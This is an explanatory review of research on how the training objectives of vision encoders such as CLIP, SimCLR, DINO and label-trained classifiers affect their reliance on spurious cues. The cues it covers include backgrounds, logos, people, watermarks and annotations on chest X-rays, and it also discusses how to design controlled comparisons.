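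The training objectives can't be fully ranked. SimCLR scores higher than training on labels in the cue-conflict test, but slightly lower when the label-trained classifier learns from the same altered images as SimCLR. The exemplar method also matches altered copies of photographs, yet it had the lowest shape bias of all. No study has compared all the main objectives on all the tests while keeping the architecture, images and length of training the same. The scores can rank only particular trained models on a particular test.

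A model with a higher shape score does not necessarily use better evidence. Tench, for example, have an outline similar to that of other fish in the carp family, but they have very small scales and are often olive green. Someone who needs to tell these species apart would want the model to use texture and colour as well as shape.

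## Backgrounds, people, watermarks and written text across training objectives

Most users would accept an object's shape, texture and colour as evidence for its label because they belong to the object. A lake, an angler or a printed logo is separate from the fish or truck in the photograph, and a model that relies on one of these cues will often fail when the cue is missing. Some of these cues affect almost every model researchers have tested, while others mainly affect models trained with one kind of objective.

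### Noisy and replaced backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues used their noise test to compare training methods. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), meaning that noise on the background harmed them most relative to noise on the object. SimCLR had the next lowest. Models with contrastive training (SimCLR or CLIP) generally had a lower RFS than models with ordinary training on labels, and this held for CLIP's transformers as well as for the ResNets.

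Adversarial training also uses labels, but it minimises the loss after the most harmful small change to each image:

loss = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ −log p_y(x + δ) ]

Here *x* is the image, δ is a change to its pixels, ε is the largest change allowed, and p_y is the probability given to the correct category. In practice, an algorithm searches for a harmful change and the network trains on the altered image. The ordinary ResNets had the same architecture and trained on the same ImageNet photographs and labels, so the change to the loss is the most likely cause of the lower RFS. Moayeri and colleagues found this surprising, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to weakness against adversarial changes. The size of ε made little difference to RFS.

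The other comparisons are less controlled. SimCLR learned from the same photographs as the ordinary ResNets but with different alterations, and CLIP learned from a much larger collection of images with captions. The alterations may matter a good deal. The ViT and DeiT families of transformers both learned from labels, yet DeiT had a much lower RFS. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that DeiT's heavy image alterations made it more sensitive to backgrounds, although the ViTs had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

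All the encoders exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images. Among networks of ResNet-50's size, accuracy was 99.1% with labels, 96.3% with CLIP, 93.9% with SimCLR and 93.8% with adversarial training. The SimCLR and adversarially trained networks therefore each made about seven times as many errors on clean images as the network trained with labels. RFS corrects for how well a model withstands noise overall, but not for these differences in clean accuracy. Noise anywhere in the image may more easily disrupt a representation that separates the classes less clearly.

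A second intervention partly confirms the ranking. When the researchers painted the backgrounds grey, adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy. In the noise experiments, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets when the noise was weak, but their RFS rose as the noise grew stronger, while that of the ResNets stayed about the same.

Foreground sensitivity also varied by class. Across models of roughly equal size, it was low for ships and birds, and background noise often hurt performance on them more than noise on the object did. The ViTs were an exception, with high foreground sensitivity for every class. An average over ten classes can therefore hide a model's strong reliance on water to recognize ships.

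Noise damages a background without replacing it with a misleading one. A test called ImageNet-9 does replace it. It pastes an object onto a background from another photograph, either of the same category or of a random one, and measures how far accuracy falls from the first case to the second. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, used this test on models with several training objectives:

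| Encoder | Training | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3, linear probe | 7.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE, fine-tuned on labels | 4.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | labels | 6.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | MAE, fine-tuned on labels | 3.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's captions | 3.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-400M captions | 4.5 |

MoCo v3, which learns by matching crops, relied on backgrounds more than the label-trained transformer of the same design, which agrees with SimCLR's low RFS. The two tests gave conflicting results for CLIP, which had a lower RFS than label-trained models but lost less accuracy when the background changed. This may be because Moayeri and colleagues gave CLIP a linear probe, while Li and colleagues used zero-shot classification. The evidence that matching crops increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence on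 matching captions is mixed. CounterAnimal doesn't settle the question, because its ranking of CLIP models and ImageNet classifiers depended on which model the researchers had used to choose the photographs.

### Logos and people in four ResNet-50 encoders

A background contains many things, so these tests can't show which of them a model uses. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for specific cues in three encoders trained without category labels (CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins) and compared them with a label-trained network. All four were versions of ResNet-50. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

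The researchers first used BiLRP to find which parts of two photographs made their representations similar. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came from a printed logo in the lower left corner of each, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' came from the trucks. For photographs of fish, all three models responded to people and hardly at all to the fish. CLIP responded mainly to faces, and the other two mainly to bodies. The label-trained network focused on the fish and the trucks, although it didn't match parts precisely and could pair one truck's wheels with another's roof.

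These maps cover selected pairs of photographs, so the researchers also measured the accuracy of linear classifiers for eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. For trucks, they added a logo like the one in the garbage truck photographs to every test image. For fish, they used an object detector to separate photographs with people from those without. The preprint gives these accuracies:

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish, all | Fish with people | Fish without people |
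|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The evidence about the logo is strong. Changing only the logo raised CLIP's errors on the 400 truck photographs from 60 to 78. Of those 78, 55.1% were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% of the errors for each of the other encoders. Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the five feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy was afterwards 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it, so those maps carried most of the logo's effect. Removing 20 maps lowered both figures to 81.2%, presumably because some of them also carried useful information.

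The evidence about people is weaker and harder to interpret. In ImageNet, some kinds of fish appear with people much more often than others. Suppose 90% of tench photographs and 10% of goldfish photographs include a person, and a model answers "tench" whenever there is a person and "goldfish" otherwise. It labels 90% of all the photographs correctly. With the two species weighted equally, its accuracy is only 50% on the photographs with people and 50% on those without. A model that relies on the presence of people should therefore lose accuracy in both groups.

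The scores of all four encoders fell, including the label-trained one. Barlow Twins fell by 7.5 points on photographs with people, the largest fall in the table, but by 2.0 on photographs without them. Averaged over both groups, the falls were 3.2 points for the label-trained network, 3.4 for CLIP, 3.7 for SimCLR and 4.8 for Barlow Twins. This order fits the maps, but the differences are small. In the group with people, the researchers weighted each kind of fish to count as at most ten photographs, or 160 in total, so a difference of two or three points between encoders could be chance. Photographs without people may also be harder for other reasons, such as murky water.

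Six of the 16 kinds of fish, including tench, sturgeon and coho salmon, appear with people most often. On photographs with people, more than 70% of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins were incorrect predictions of one of these six, compared with 55.4% for the label-trained network. An even spread of errors over all 16 kinds would give 37.5%. Some of the six look alike, which would cause some of these errors without any reliance on people, but that doesn't explain why the share was higher for the two crop-matching encoders.

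### Why the logo affects only CLIP

Kauffmann and colleagues explain these differences by what each objective rewards. Text and faces often help match an image to its caption, so CLIP's training makes the model rely on them more. In SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the cropping that favours people near the centre also makes a logo in the corner much less useful, because most crops leave it out.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each crop is a randomly placed square with half the width and height of the image. Every crop contains the exact centre of the image. A point one tenth of the way in from the left edge and one tenth up from the bottom is in a crop only if the crop starts within one tenth of the image's width and height from those edges, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Two independent crops both contain the point with a probability of 0.16%. Cues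 that appear in only one crop don't help match the two. SimCLR's crops vary in size and shape, so the real numbers differ, but central cues still have a large advantage.

Training on captions doesn't favour the centre of the image in this way. If a caption names the company that owns a truck, the model can use the company's logo to match the image to its caption, wherever the logo appears. This explanation fits the results, but Kauffmann and colleagues didn't test it by changing only the objective. CLIP also learned from different photographs, and web images may contain more logos than ImageNet does.

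They conclude that shortcuts in these encoders come more from the training method than from the data. The logo results support this better than the results for people. The linear classifiers for all four encoders learned from the same truck photographs, in which the logo was correlated with garbage trucks, but only the classifier using CLIP's representation relied on the logo. The presence of people affected all four classifiers to some extent.

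### Printed marks on chest X-rays

A shortcut in an encoder can pass into every classifier that uses its representations. Kauffmann and colleagues studied this in PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model further trained on radiology images and their captions. They fitted a linear classifier to its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images from before the pandemic, all negative. A public GitHub collection, gathered from many places, supplied 342 positive and 193 negative images.

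The classifier had an accuracy of 88.6% on the test set, with positive and negative images counted equally. It correctly classified all 45 negative test images from the NIH but misclassified 10 of the 25 from GitHub as positive. The false positive rate was therefore 14% across all negative test images (10 of 70) but 40% on the GitHub images, which are more varied and closer to what a hospital would see.

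BiLRP traced the similarity between positive X-rays to printed annotations instead of the lungs. Maps of the classifier's decisions also highlighted annotations, including marks in the upper right corner that the classifier used as evidence against COVID-19. The negative images from GitHub lacked the marks typical of the NIH images, so the classifier had less evidence for labeling them negative.

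CLIP's sensitivity to text makes this failure more likely, but the classifier's training images would have encouraged it with almost any encoder. Every positive image came from GitHub and about 94% of the negative ones came from the NIH, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. The researchers didn't run the same test with a self-supervised or label-trained encoder. The case therefore shows how a shortcut can pass from an encoder to a diagnosis, but not that training on captions is worse for X-rays than other kinds of training.

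### The carton watermark

Li and colleagues found a watermark that affects models regardless of training objective. Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" category have Chinese characters printed across the centre, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has this watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognises 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation photographs overall.

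To measure the effect, the researchers created a test set called ImageNet-W by printing a transparent watermark, Chinese characters that mean "shortcut", across every validation photograph. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average fall was 10.7 points over the 19 models in their main comparison and about 9 points over all 32 models they tested. Every model lost accuracy overall but became better at recognising cartons.

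The two changes measure different things. A watermark can lower accuracy simply by covering part of the object, but covering a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise. The gain on cartons is therefore better evidence of the shortcut. These are some of the results, along with the rise in the average probability of "carton" over the photographs of all 1,000 categories:

| Encoder | Training | Fall in accuracy (points) | Gain on cartons (points) | Rise in "carton" probability (points) |
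|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3, linear probe | 20.7 | 44 | 2.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 6.7 | 26 | 0.73 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo v3, linear probe | 16.0 | 22 | 1.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE, fine-tuned on labels | 4.6 | 24 | 0.67 |
| ViT-L/16 | labels | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, OpenAI's captions | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-400M captions | 4.9 | 12 | 0.03 |

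The training objective has no consistent effect in this table. With a ResNet-50, MoCo v3 lost less accuracy than the label-trained network, but with a ViT-B/16 it lost more than twice as much. The order is reversed for the gain on cartons. Architecture made a larger difference. With label training, accuracy fell by 26.7 points in a ResNet-50 but only 6.7 in a ViT-B/16.

By contrast, the watermark hardly ever made CLIP classify other objects as cartons, since it raised their average probability of "carton" by a few hundredths of a percentage point at most. Most of CLIP's fall in accuracy must therefore have another cause, such as the watermark hiding part of the object. The watermark did still help CLIP recognize actual cartons. The 12-point gain in accuracy is imprecise, because it amounts to six of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of cartons. On a second set of test photographs, only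 ten of which showed cartons, the same two CLIP models gained nothing in accuracy on the cartons, although their average probability of "carton" still rose by 4 and 9 points.

To see whether the content of the watermark mattered, the researchers changed its text and tested the ResNet-50 again:

| Watermark | Fall in accuracy (points) | Gain on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "shortcut" in Chinese, three times | 26.6 | 40 |
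| "one" to "six" in Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| "shortcut" in English | 6.4 | 8 |
| letters "a" to "l" | 5.5 | 4 |
| Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |

The more the watermark looked like those in the training photographs, the more it helped the network recognize cartons. The meaning of the text seems not to have mattered, since the word "shortcut" had a strong effect when written in Chinese and a weak one in English. The network responded to dense, complex characters as a visual pattern.

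This helps explain why the shortcut occurs under so many objectives. MoCo v3 and MAE don't learn category names in their first stage of training, but both then had a readout or further training with ImageNet's labels, which could connect the pattern with cartons if the encoder still represented the pattern. CLIP's zero-shot readout used no ImageNet labels, but Li and colleagues found many watermarked photographs of cartons in LAION, one of the collections used to train CLIP models. Factories put these watermarks on their web photographs, so the same correlation can enter any collection taken from the web.

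Training on ImageNet's labels also seems to strengthen the association between the watermark and cartons. Li and colleagues tested four SWAG encoders, trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, with both a linear probe and full fine-tuning on ImageNet. For all four, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons more after fine-tuning than with the linear probe. The gains for the ViT-L/16 were 20 and 6 points, respectively. But the watermark reduced overall accuracy less in the fine-tuned versions, so reliance on the watermark for cartons and general resistance to watermarks are partly separate.

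### Words that name something else

A carton watermark works as a visual pattern, but text can also mislead a model through its meaning. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 with watermarks associated with the wrong category, such as a "husky" watermark on photographs of cats. Each encoder was frozen and paired with a small neural network as its readout, so differences between the three don't come from using text prompts with only some models.

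DINOv2 was robust to these watermarks, while the researchers describe CLIP and SigLIP as sensitive to text. We would expect this from their training objectives. Captions can teach an encoder that the word "husky" and a picture of a husky belong together, but DINOv2 learns only from images, and its objective doesn't directly reward representing the two similarly. The encoders also differed in size and training images, so the objective may not explain the whole difference. The researchers used ten categories and chose the most damaging watermarks, so the test measures worst cases.

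Their main experiment asked whether removing the watermark from a representation would undo the damage. They looked for a direction **v** of length 1 in the representation that stands for the watermark, then subtracted the part of the representation *h* that lies along it:

h_new = h − (v · h) v

If *h* is (3, 4) and **v** is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The measure of success, called steering disparity, is the share of the lost accuracy that remains lost:

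SD = (A_clean − A_removed) / (A_clean − A_watermark)

A_clean is the accuracy on ordinary photographs, A_watermark is the accuracy with the watermark, and A_removed is the accuracy with the watermark after subtracting the direction. If these are 90%, 70% and 88%, SD is 2/20, or 0.1.

For SigLIP, the best methods left very little of the damage. One method computes the difference between the representations of each photograph with and without the watermark, then takes the direction in which these differences vary most. Its SD was 0.04 for a "husky" watermark on cats and 0.15 for a "church" watermark on goldfish. Much of the watermark's effect on the label therefore passes through a single direction in SigLIP's representation.

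The direction that best detects a watermark or other written text in a representation may not be the one the readout relies on for the label. In the goldfish test, a linear classifier trained to detect the watermark had an F1 score of 0.97, but removing its direction left 69% of the damage. The method with an SD of 0.15 had an F1 score of only 0.54.

The two kinds of watermark can lead to opposite conclusions about the same training objective. A self-supervised encoder may be insensitive to the word "husky", while a classifier trained on its features still recognises cartons by Chinese characters. A test with misleading words would miss the classifier's reliance on those characters, because that reliance doesn't depend on what they mean.

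### Spurious gaps in 89 models

Testing one cue at a time can show that models share a particular shortcut, but not how similar their reliance is in general. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, compared 89 models using the 630 spurious features from Singla and colleagues' survey of ImageNet. For each category, they ranked the photographs by how strongly the spurious features appeared in them:

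spuriosity of x = (1 / |S|) Σ_(i in S) (r_i(x) − μ_i) / σ_i

*S* is the set of spurious features for the category, r_i(x) is how strongly feature *i* responds to photograph *x*, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the category. A photograph of an otter in rippling water might score 2, and one of an otter on grass might score −1.

The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation photographs of a category minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. Averaged over categories, every model had a positive gap, mostly between 10 and 30 points. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between categories as between models. The same categories tended to have large gaps in different models, and the correlation between two models' gaps across categories averaged 0.69 over pairs of models.

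One way to read this number is to split each model's gap for a category into a part that all models share and a part that is particular to the model:

gap(m, c) = s(c) + e(m, c)

If the second part is independent between models and has the same variance in each, the correlation between two models equals:

r = var(s) / (var(s) + var(e))

A correlation of 0.69 then means that 69% of the variation between categories is shared, while the other 31% is specific to each model or due to chance. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data affect reliance on spurious features far more than the training method does.

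Shared shortcuts may not explain all of the correlation between models. All the models were tested on the same 20 photographs per category. If the ten otters on land are also small or partly hidden, every model will do worse on them, and the correlation will rise even if no model uses water. The study can't rule this out because it compares existing photographs rather than changing a cue within one photograph.

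In 15.7% of the categories, the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the spurious feature was strongly present. The average gap for "car wheel" was −54.2 points, because models often classify photographs that show much of the car's body as a car instead. Many of these photographs contain two objects from ImageNet's list, so the model's answer may be just as correct as the label. For the five categories with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked photographs contained more than one such object, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked.

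Zero-shot CLIP was more accurate on photographs without the spurious features than the general pattern would predict from its accuracy on photographs with them. Adversarially trained models were less accurate than predicted, which matches their low RFS. (The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for the two, but its detailed results and a footnote agree that CLIP was unusually robust.) CLIP's result could come from its objective or from its training data. The study can't separate the two, because almost all the other models had learned from ImageNet and CLIP had learned from other data.

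The results also depend on the choice of features, which all come from a single adversarially trained ResNet-50. This works well for cues that many ImageNet models share, but it may exaggerate how much adversarially trained models rely on spurious features. It could also miss a cue that only CLIP uses, because a cue that the ResNet-50 ignored would never enter the ranking. CLIP can therefore appear robust here and still make errors on trucks with logos. To find shortcuts specific to an objective, researchers need to search for cues in a model trained with that objective, as Kauffmann and colleagues did, and then test the same cues in the other models.

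## Is it the objective, the data or the readout?

Published models with different training objectives usually differ in several other ways too. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared public models that had learned from labels with public CLIP models. Two of them had the same transformer design:

| | Label-trained ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
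| Loss | cross-entropy over categories | matching images with captions |
| Training images | ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, then with 1,000 | LAION-400M |
| Readout | trained class scores | text prompts |
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 67.0% |

The CLIP models had a higher shape bias than the label-trained ones, by 7 and 12 points in the two architectures tested. The loss, the images or the readout could each have caused the difference. Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the number or quality of the training images.

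*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) compares DINOv2 with a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and states that the two differ only in their training objective. But *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists DINOv2's training data as LVD-142M, a different collection. In the 2026 comparison, the label-trained model represented groups of ImageNet categories more clearly, which could be because of the labels or because it was trained on ImageNet's own photographs.

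Differences in architecture are a further complication, since Hermann and colleagues found that greater depth alone can increase a network's bias towards easy cues.

### The ideal experiment

To isolate the objective, a researcher would train the same network design several times, each time from the same starting weights and on the same photographs in the same order, changing only the loss. The researcher would then fit the same kind of readout to each encoder, using the same labelled photographs. Finally, they would alter one cue at a time, such as the angler, and record how much each model's answers changed.

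Comparing objectives requires more than one training run for each, because the evidence a model relies on can vary between runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random steps in training. Models with the same accuracy on ordinary tests performed differently on stress tests, both in computer vision and in medical imaging. With only one model per objective, a difference between them may therefore be due to chance.

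Suppose that removing the angler lowers accuracy by 12, 15 and 18 points in three runs with objective A, and by 20, 23 and 26 points in three runs with objective B. The averages are 15 and 23. A researcher can compare the gap between them with the variation between runs:

t = (m_B − m_A) / √(s_A²/n + s_B²/n)

Here *m* is the average for an objective, *s* is the standard deviation across its runs and *n* is the number of runs. Both standard deviations are 3, so *t* is 8 / 2.4, or about 3.3, which is fairly good evidence of a real difference. With one run of each objective, the researcher could have measured a gap anywhere from 2 to 14 points. If the runs had varied three times as much around the same averages, *t* would have been only 1.1.

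The researcher should also repeat the experiment with a second set of photographs and a second readout. An objective might increase reliance on anglers only if anglers are common in the training photographs, or only if the readout is trained on photographs in which anglers predict the species.

Even this design can't make everything equal. DINO needs several crops of each photograph, while a classifier can learn from one. Strong image augmentations suit some losses better than others, and they seem to explain why SimCLR produces a stronger shape bias than ordinary label training. Captions also contain information that labels lack, so training on captions changes both the loss function and what the model has to predict.

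Lin and colleagues came close to this design by training two small transformers that differed only in a patch-level loss, but they measured a pattern in the representation rather than reliance on a cue. Other studies have measured something closer to reliance, with less complete controls.

### Planted marks on chest X-rays

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, planted a shortcut and tested whether a network's initial training on chest X-rays affected how much it relied on that shortcut. They started with two copies of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. One learned to detect five findings in the X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs, from yes-or-no labels. The other learned to match the same X-rays with their written reports.

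Each finding had its own symbol. During training, 81% of the X-rays carried the symbols for the findings that were present, 9% carried the symbols for the findings that were absent, and 10% had no symbols. Palepu and Beam added the symbols to the images after the reports were written, so the reports never mentioned them. They expected this to make the report-trained network less likely to use the symbols.

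Both networks then had further training on about 2,200 labelled X-rays without symbols. The test used 234 other X-rays in three versions. One version had no symbols, one had a finding's symbol on every X-ray with that finding, and one had it on every X-ray without the finding. These are the average AUCs over the five findings, where 0.5 is chance:

| Initial training | Further training | No symbols | Symbols agree | Symbols oppose |
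|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | no | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Reports | no | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Labels | yes | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports | yes | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUC of 0.012 means that the label-trained network nearly always gave the higher score to the X-ray with the symbol, even though that X-ray lacked the finding. Further training on clean images barely changed this. After the same training, the report-trained network could usually rank the X-rays correctly despite the misleading symbols.

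The two networks had the same architecture and learned from the same X-rays with the same planted symbols, so these can't explain the difference. Palepu and Beam suggest that a report is a more detailed target than a few yes-or-no labels. The symbols provide almost all the information in the labels, but they can't be used to match reports to individual patients who have the same findings. The report-trained network can therefore lower its loss further by using other evidence in the X-ray.

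But the report-trained network relied heavily on the symbols before the further training. The difference between its AUCs with agreeing and opposing symbols was 0.78 before and 0.25 after. For the label-trained network, the difference stayed close to 1.

Part of this contrast may come from the readout. The label-trained network kept its old output layer, which had already learned to use the symbols, while the report-trained network got a new one trained only on clean X-rays. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also giving the label-trained encoder a new output layer.

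The report-trained network's loss also included a term that matched two altered copies of each X-ray. The experiment therefore compares two complete training methods, with one run of each on the marked images.

The result seems to conflict with Kauffmann and colleagues' finding that CLIP relied on a truck logo more than other encoders did. One possible explanation is that web captions can name the company behind a logo, whereas no report mentions the planted symbols. Training on text might then increase reliance on marks the text describes and reduce reliance on marks it leaves out. No study has tested this by adding the same mark to the images and varying only whether the captions mention it.

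### Species labels or descriptions of birds

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained two ViT-B/16 encoders, both pretrained on ImageNet, in two stages. In the first stage, one encoder learned to name 200 species of bird, and the other learned to help a language model write descriptions of the same photographs. The descriptions covered features such as the colour of the crown and beak but left out the species and the background. In the second stage, both encoders learned to name the species, using the same training settings.

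The final accuracies were similar, at 85.7% for the encoder that began with labels and 84.7% for the one that began with captions. Kibria and Lafond then made attribution maps and measured the share of each map's total that lay outside the bird. With maps that use gradients, the share was 68.5% for the label-first encoder and 61.4% for the caption-first one. With maps based only on attention, the shares were 61.2% and 56.4%.

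The researchers trained each version three times, and the difference went in the same direction in every run. They also report extremely small *p*-values, but these come from 8,646 comparisons of maps for individual images, pooled over the three runs. Testing more images makes the averages for these particular encoders more precise, but there are still only three training runs per objective, so we can't treat the *p*-values as evidence about all encoders trained in these ways.

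The descriptions left out the background, which may have taught the encoder to ignore it. A second experiment used captions that also described the surroundings. In photographs of cats and dogs, the share of the gradient-based map outside the animal was still lower with captions (47.9%) than with labels (52.8%). Leaving out the background therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the caption-first encoder had less training on labels, since it learned the species names only in the second stage, while the other encoder learned them in both. An encoder that spent the first stage on an unrelated task would be a useful comparison.

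The maps are also a weak measure of reliance, and Kibria and Lafond caution that they are not causal. The researchers also tested the encoders by hiding parts of the image, but the result was less clear. The caption-first encoder lost confidence faster when they first hid the parts that were brightest on the map, which they take as a sign that it depended more on those parts. But it also lost confidence faster when they hid the dimmest parts first, so it may just have been more sensitive to missing patches of any kind. Replacing each bird's background with another would test reliance more directly.

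### The same images with and without captions

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images. Both used a ViT-B/16, started from random weights and trained for 20 passes through the images. Only CLIP received the captions. The researchers then fitted linear probes to both encoders for several sets of labels:

| Labels | CLIP | DINO |
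|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |

The two encoders were almost equally accurate on ImageNet but differed by 20.6 points on car models. Captions on the web often name a car's model, which would reward CLIP for telling similar cars apart. DINO can match two crops of a photograph without making that distinction.

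Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that one encoder placed close together and the other far apart, to find out what each encoder treated as similar. CLIP tended to group images by the type of object or the text in them, while DINO grouped them more by colour and style.

They also measured these tendencies with simple test images. For images of different letters and digits, the average similarity was 0.713 in CLIP and 0.877 in DINO, so CLIP separated the characters more. For patterns such as grids and dots, the average was 0.497 in CLIP and 0.478 in DINO, so DINO separated the patterns more, but only slightly. Similarities from the two encoders may not be on the same scale, so this is weak evidence that DINO is more sensitive to patterns.

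This study used the same images and architecture throughout, so it is better evidence about the objective than a comparison of public models. But it compares only one encoder of each kind, and DINO's cropping method is still part of the difference between them. It also measures what the representations contain rather than what a readout uses.

Liu and colleagues also connected each encoder to a language model that answered questions about images. With Vicuna as the language model, CLIP scored 7.5 points higher than the other encoder on questions about written text, and the two were equal on general questions. With Qwen2, CLIP's lead on text questions fell to 3.8 points, but CLIP was 3.9 points better on general questions. The encoders were the same in both cases, so the measured effect of the objective depended on the language model.

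Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison with much larger models and 2 billion web images. They trained CLIP on the images with their captions, and trained encoders on the images alone using DINOv2's method. They then changed the mixture of images. These are the scores for encoders with about 2 billion weights, each connected to the same language model:

| Method | Training images | Text and chart questions | Average over all questions |
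|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2's method | all | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| DINOv2's method | the 50.3% that contain text | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| DINOv2's method | the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 | 53.7 |

When trained on the same images, CLIP scored 9.3 points higher than the self-supervised encoder on text and charts. But selecting different training images raised the self-supervised encoder's score by up to 13.6 points, enough to overtake CLIP. Each self-supervised encoder was trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats, so images in the smaller collections were repeated many times.

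An encoder therefore doesn't need captions to learn to represent text. The experiment doesn't show that the choice of images always matters more than the objective, because the researchers didn't train CLIP on the selected images, which might have improved it too. The objective also mattered among encoders trained without captions. Masked autoencoders did better on text and charts than encoders of the same size trained on the same images with DINOv2's method.

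These scores measure whether a system can answer questions about text, not whether text affects its label for an object. They are still relevant to the earlier finding that misleading words on photographs affected CLIP and SigLIP but hardly affected DINOv2. DINOv2's robustness may come partly from training on images with less text. A self-supervised encoder trained mainly on documents would be a good test of this.

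### The case for data

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) make the strongest argument that data matters more than the objective. They wanted to explain why CLIP lost less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers on new kinds of image. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, for example, most ImageNet models lost about 12 points and CLIP lost about 6.

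More accurate models usually do better on new images as well, so the researchers used a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = A_new − β(A_ImageNet)

A_new is the model's accuracy on the new images, and β(A_ImageNet) is the accuracy we expect from ordinary ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. If ordinary models with 70% on ImageNet usually score 58% on the new images, one that scores 64% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

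Fang and colleagues found the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They then trained ResNet-50 models on these photographs with either category labels or captions. The caption-trained models were no more robust than the classifiers, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

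A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP does become more robust. The researchers took an encoder trained on these photographs with SimCLR, without captions, and then trained it as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new kinds of image, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, even though it had no text encoder.

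Changing the images affected robustness in these experiments, while changing the loss had little effect. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help mainly indirectly, by letting developers train on huge numbers of varied web images that already have captions, without paying anyone to label them.

This is good evidence about robustness, but not about which cues the models use. The new images included sketches, artworks and objects in unusual positions, and the measure uses accuracy over each whole set. Suppose one model fails on 40 of 100 such images because the usual background is missing, and another fails on 40 because the texture has changed. Both score 60%, so models with equal effective robustness can still rely on very different evidence.

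The ImageNet captions were also unusually similar to labels, since 94% of them contained the category's name. When Fang and colleagues replaced them with simple sentences such as "A photo of a [category]", accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, close to the equivalent classifier's 48.7%. The text therefore had a large effect on what the encoder learned, even with the same loss and photographs.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found one property of these models' representations associated with robustness and another associated with training on captions. Many of the robust CLIP encoders had a few numbers in their representations that were far larger than the rest. None of the less robust models had these outliers, including those trained on the ImageNet captions. All the robust CLIP models also encoded unusually many recognisable concepts, but so did the less robust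 models trained on the ImageNet captions. Crabbé and colleagues suggest that learning from language causes the second property. If so, captions can change what an encoder represents without making it more robust.

They also mention a later study that measured robustness relative to both YFCC-15M and ImageNet and found that CLIP models had no significant advantage over the others. Effective robustness therefore depends partly on which datasets serve as the baseline.

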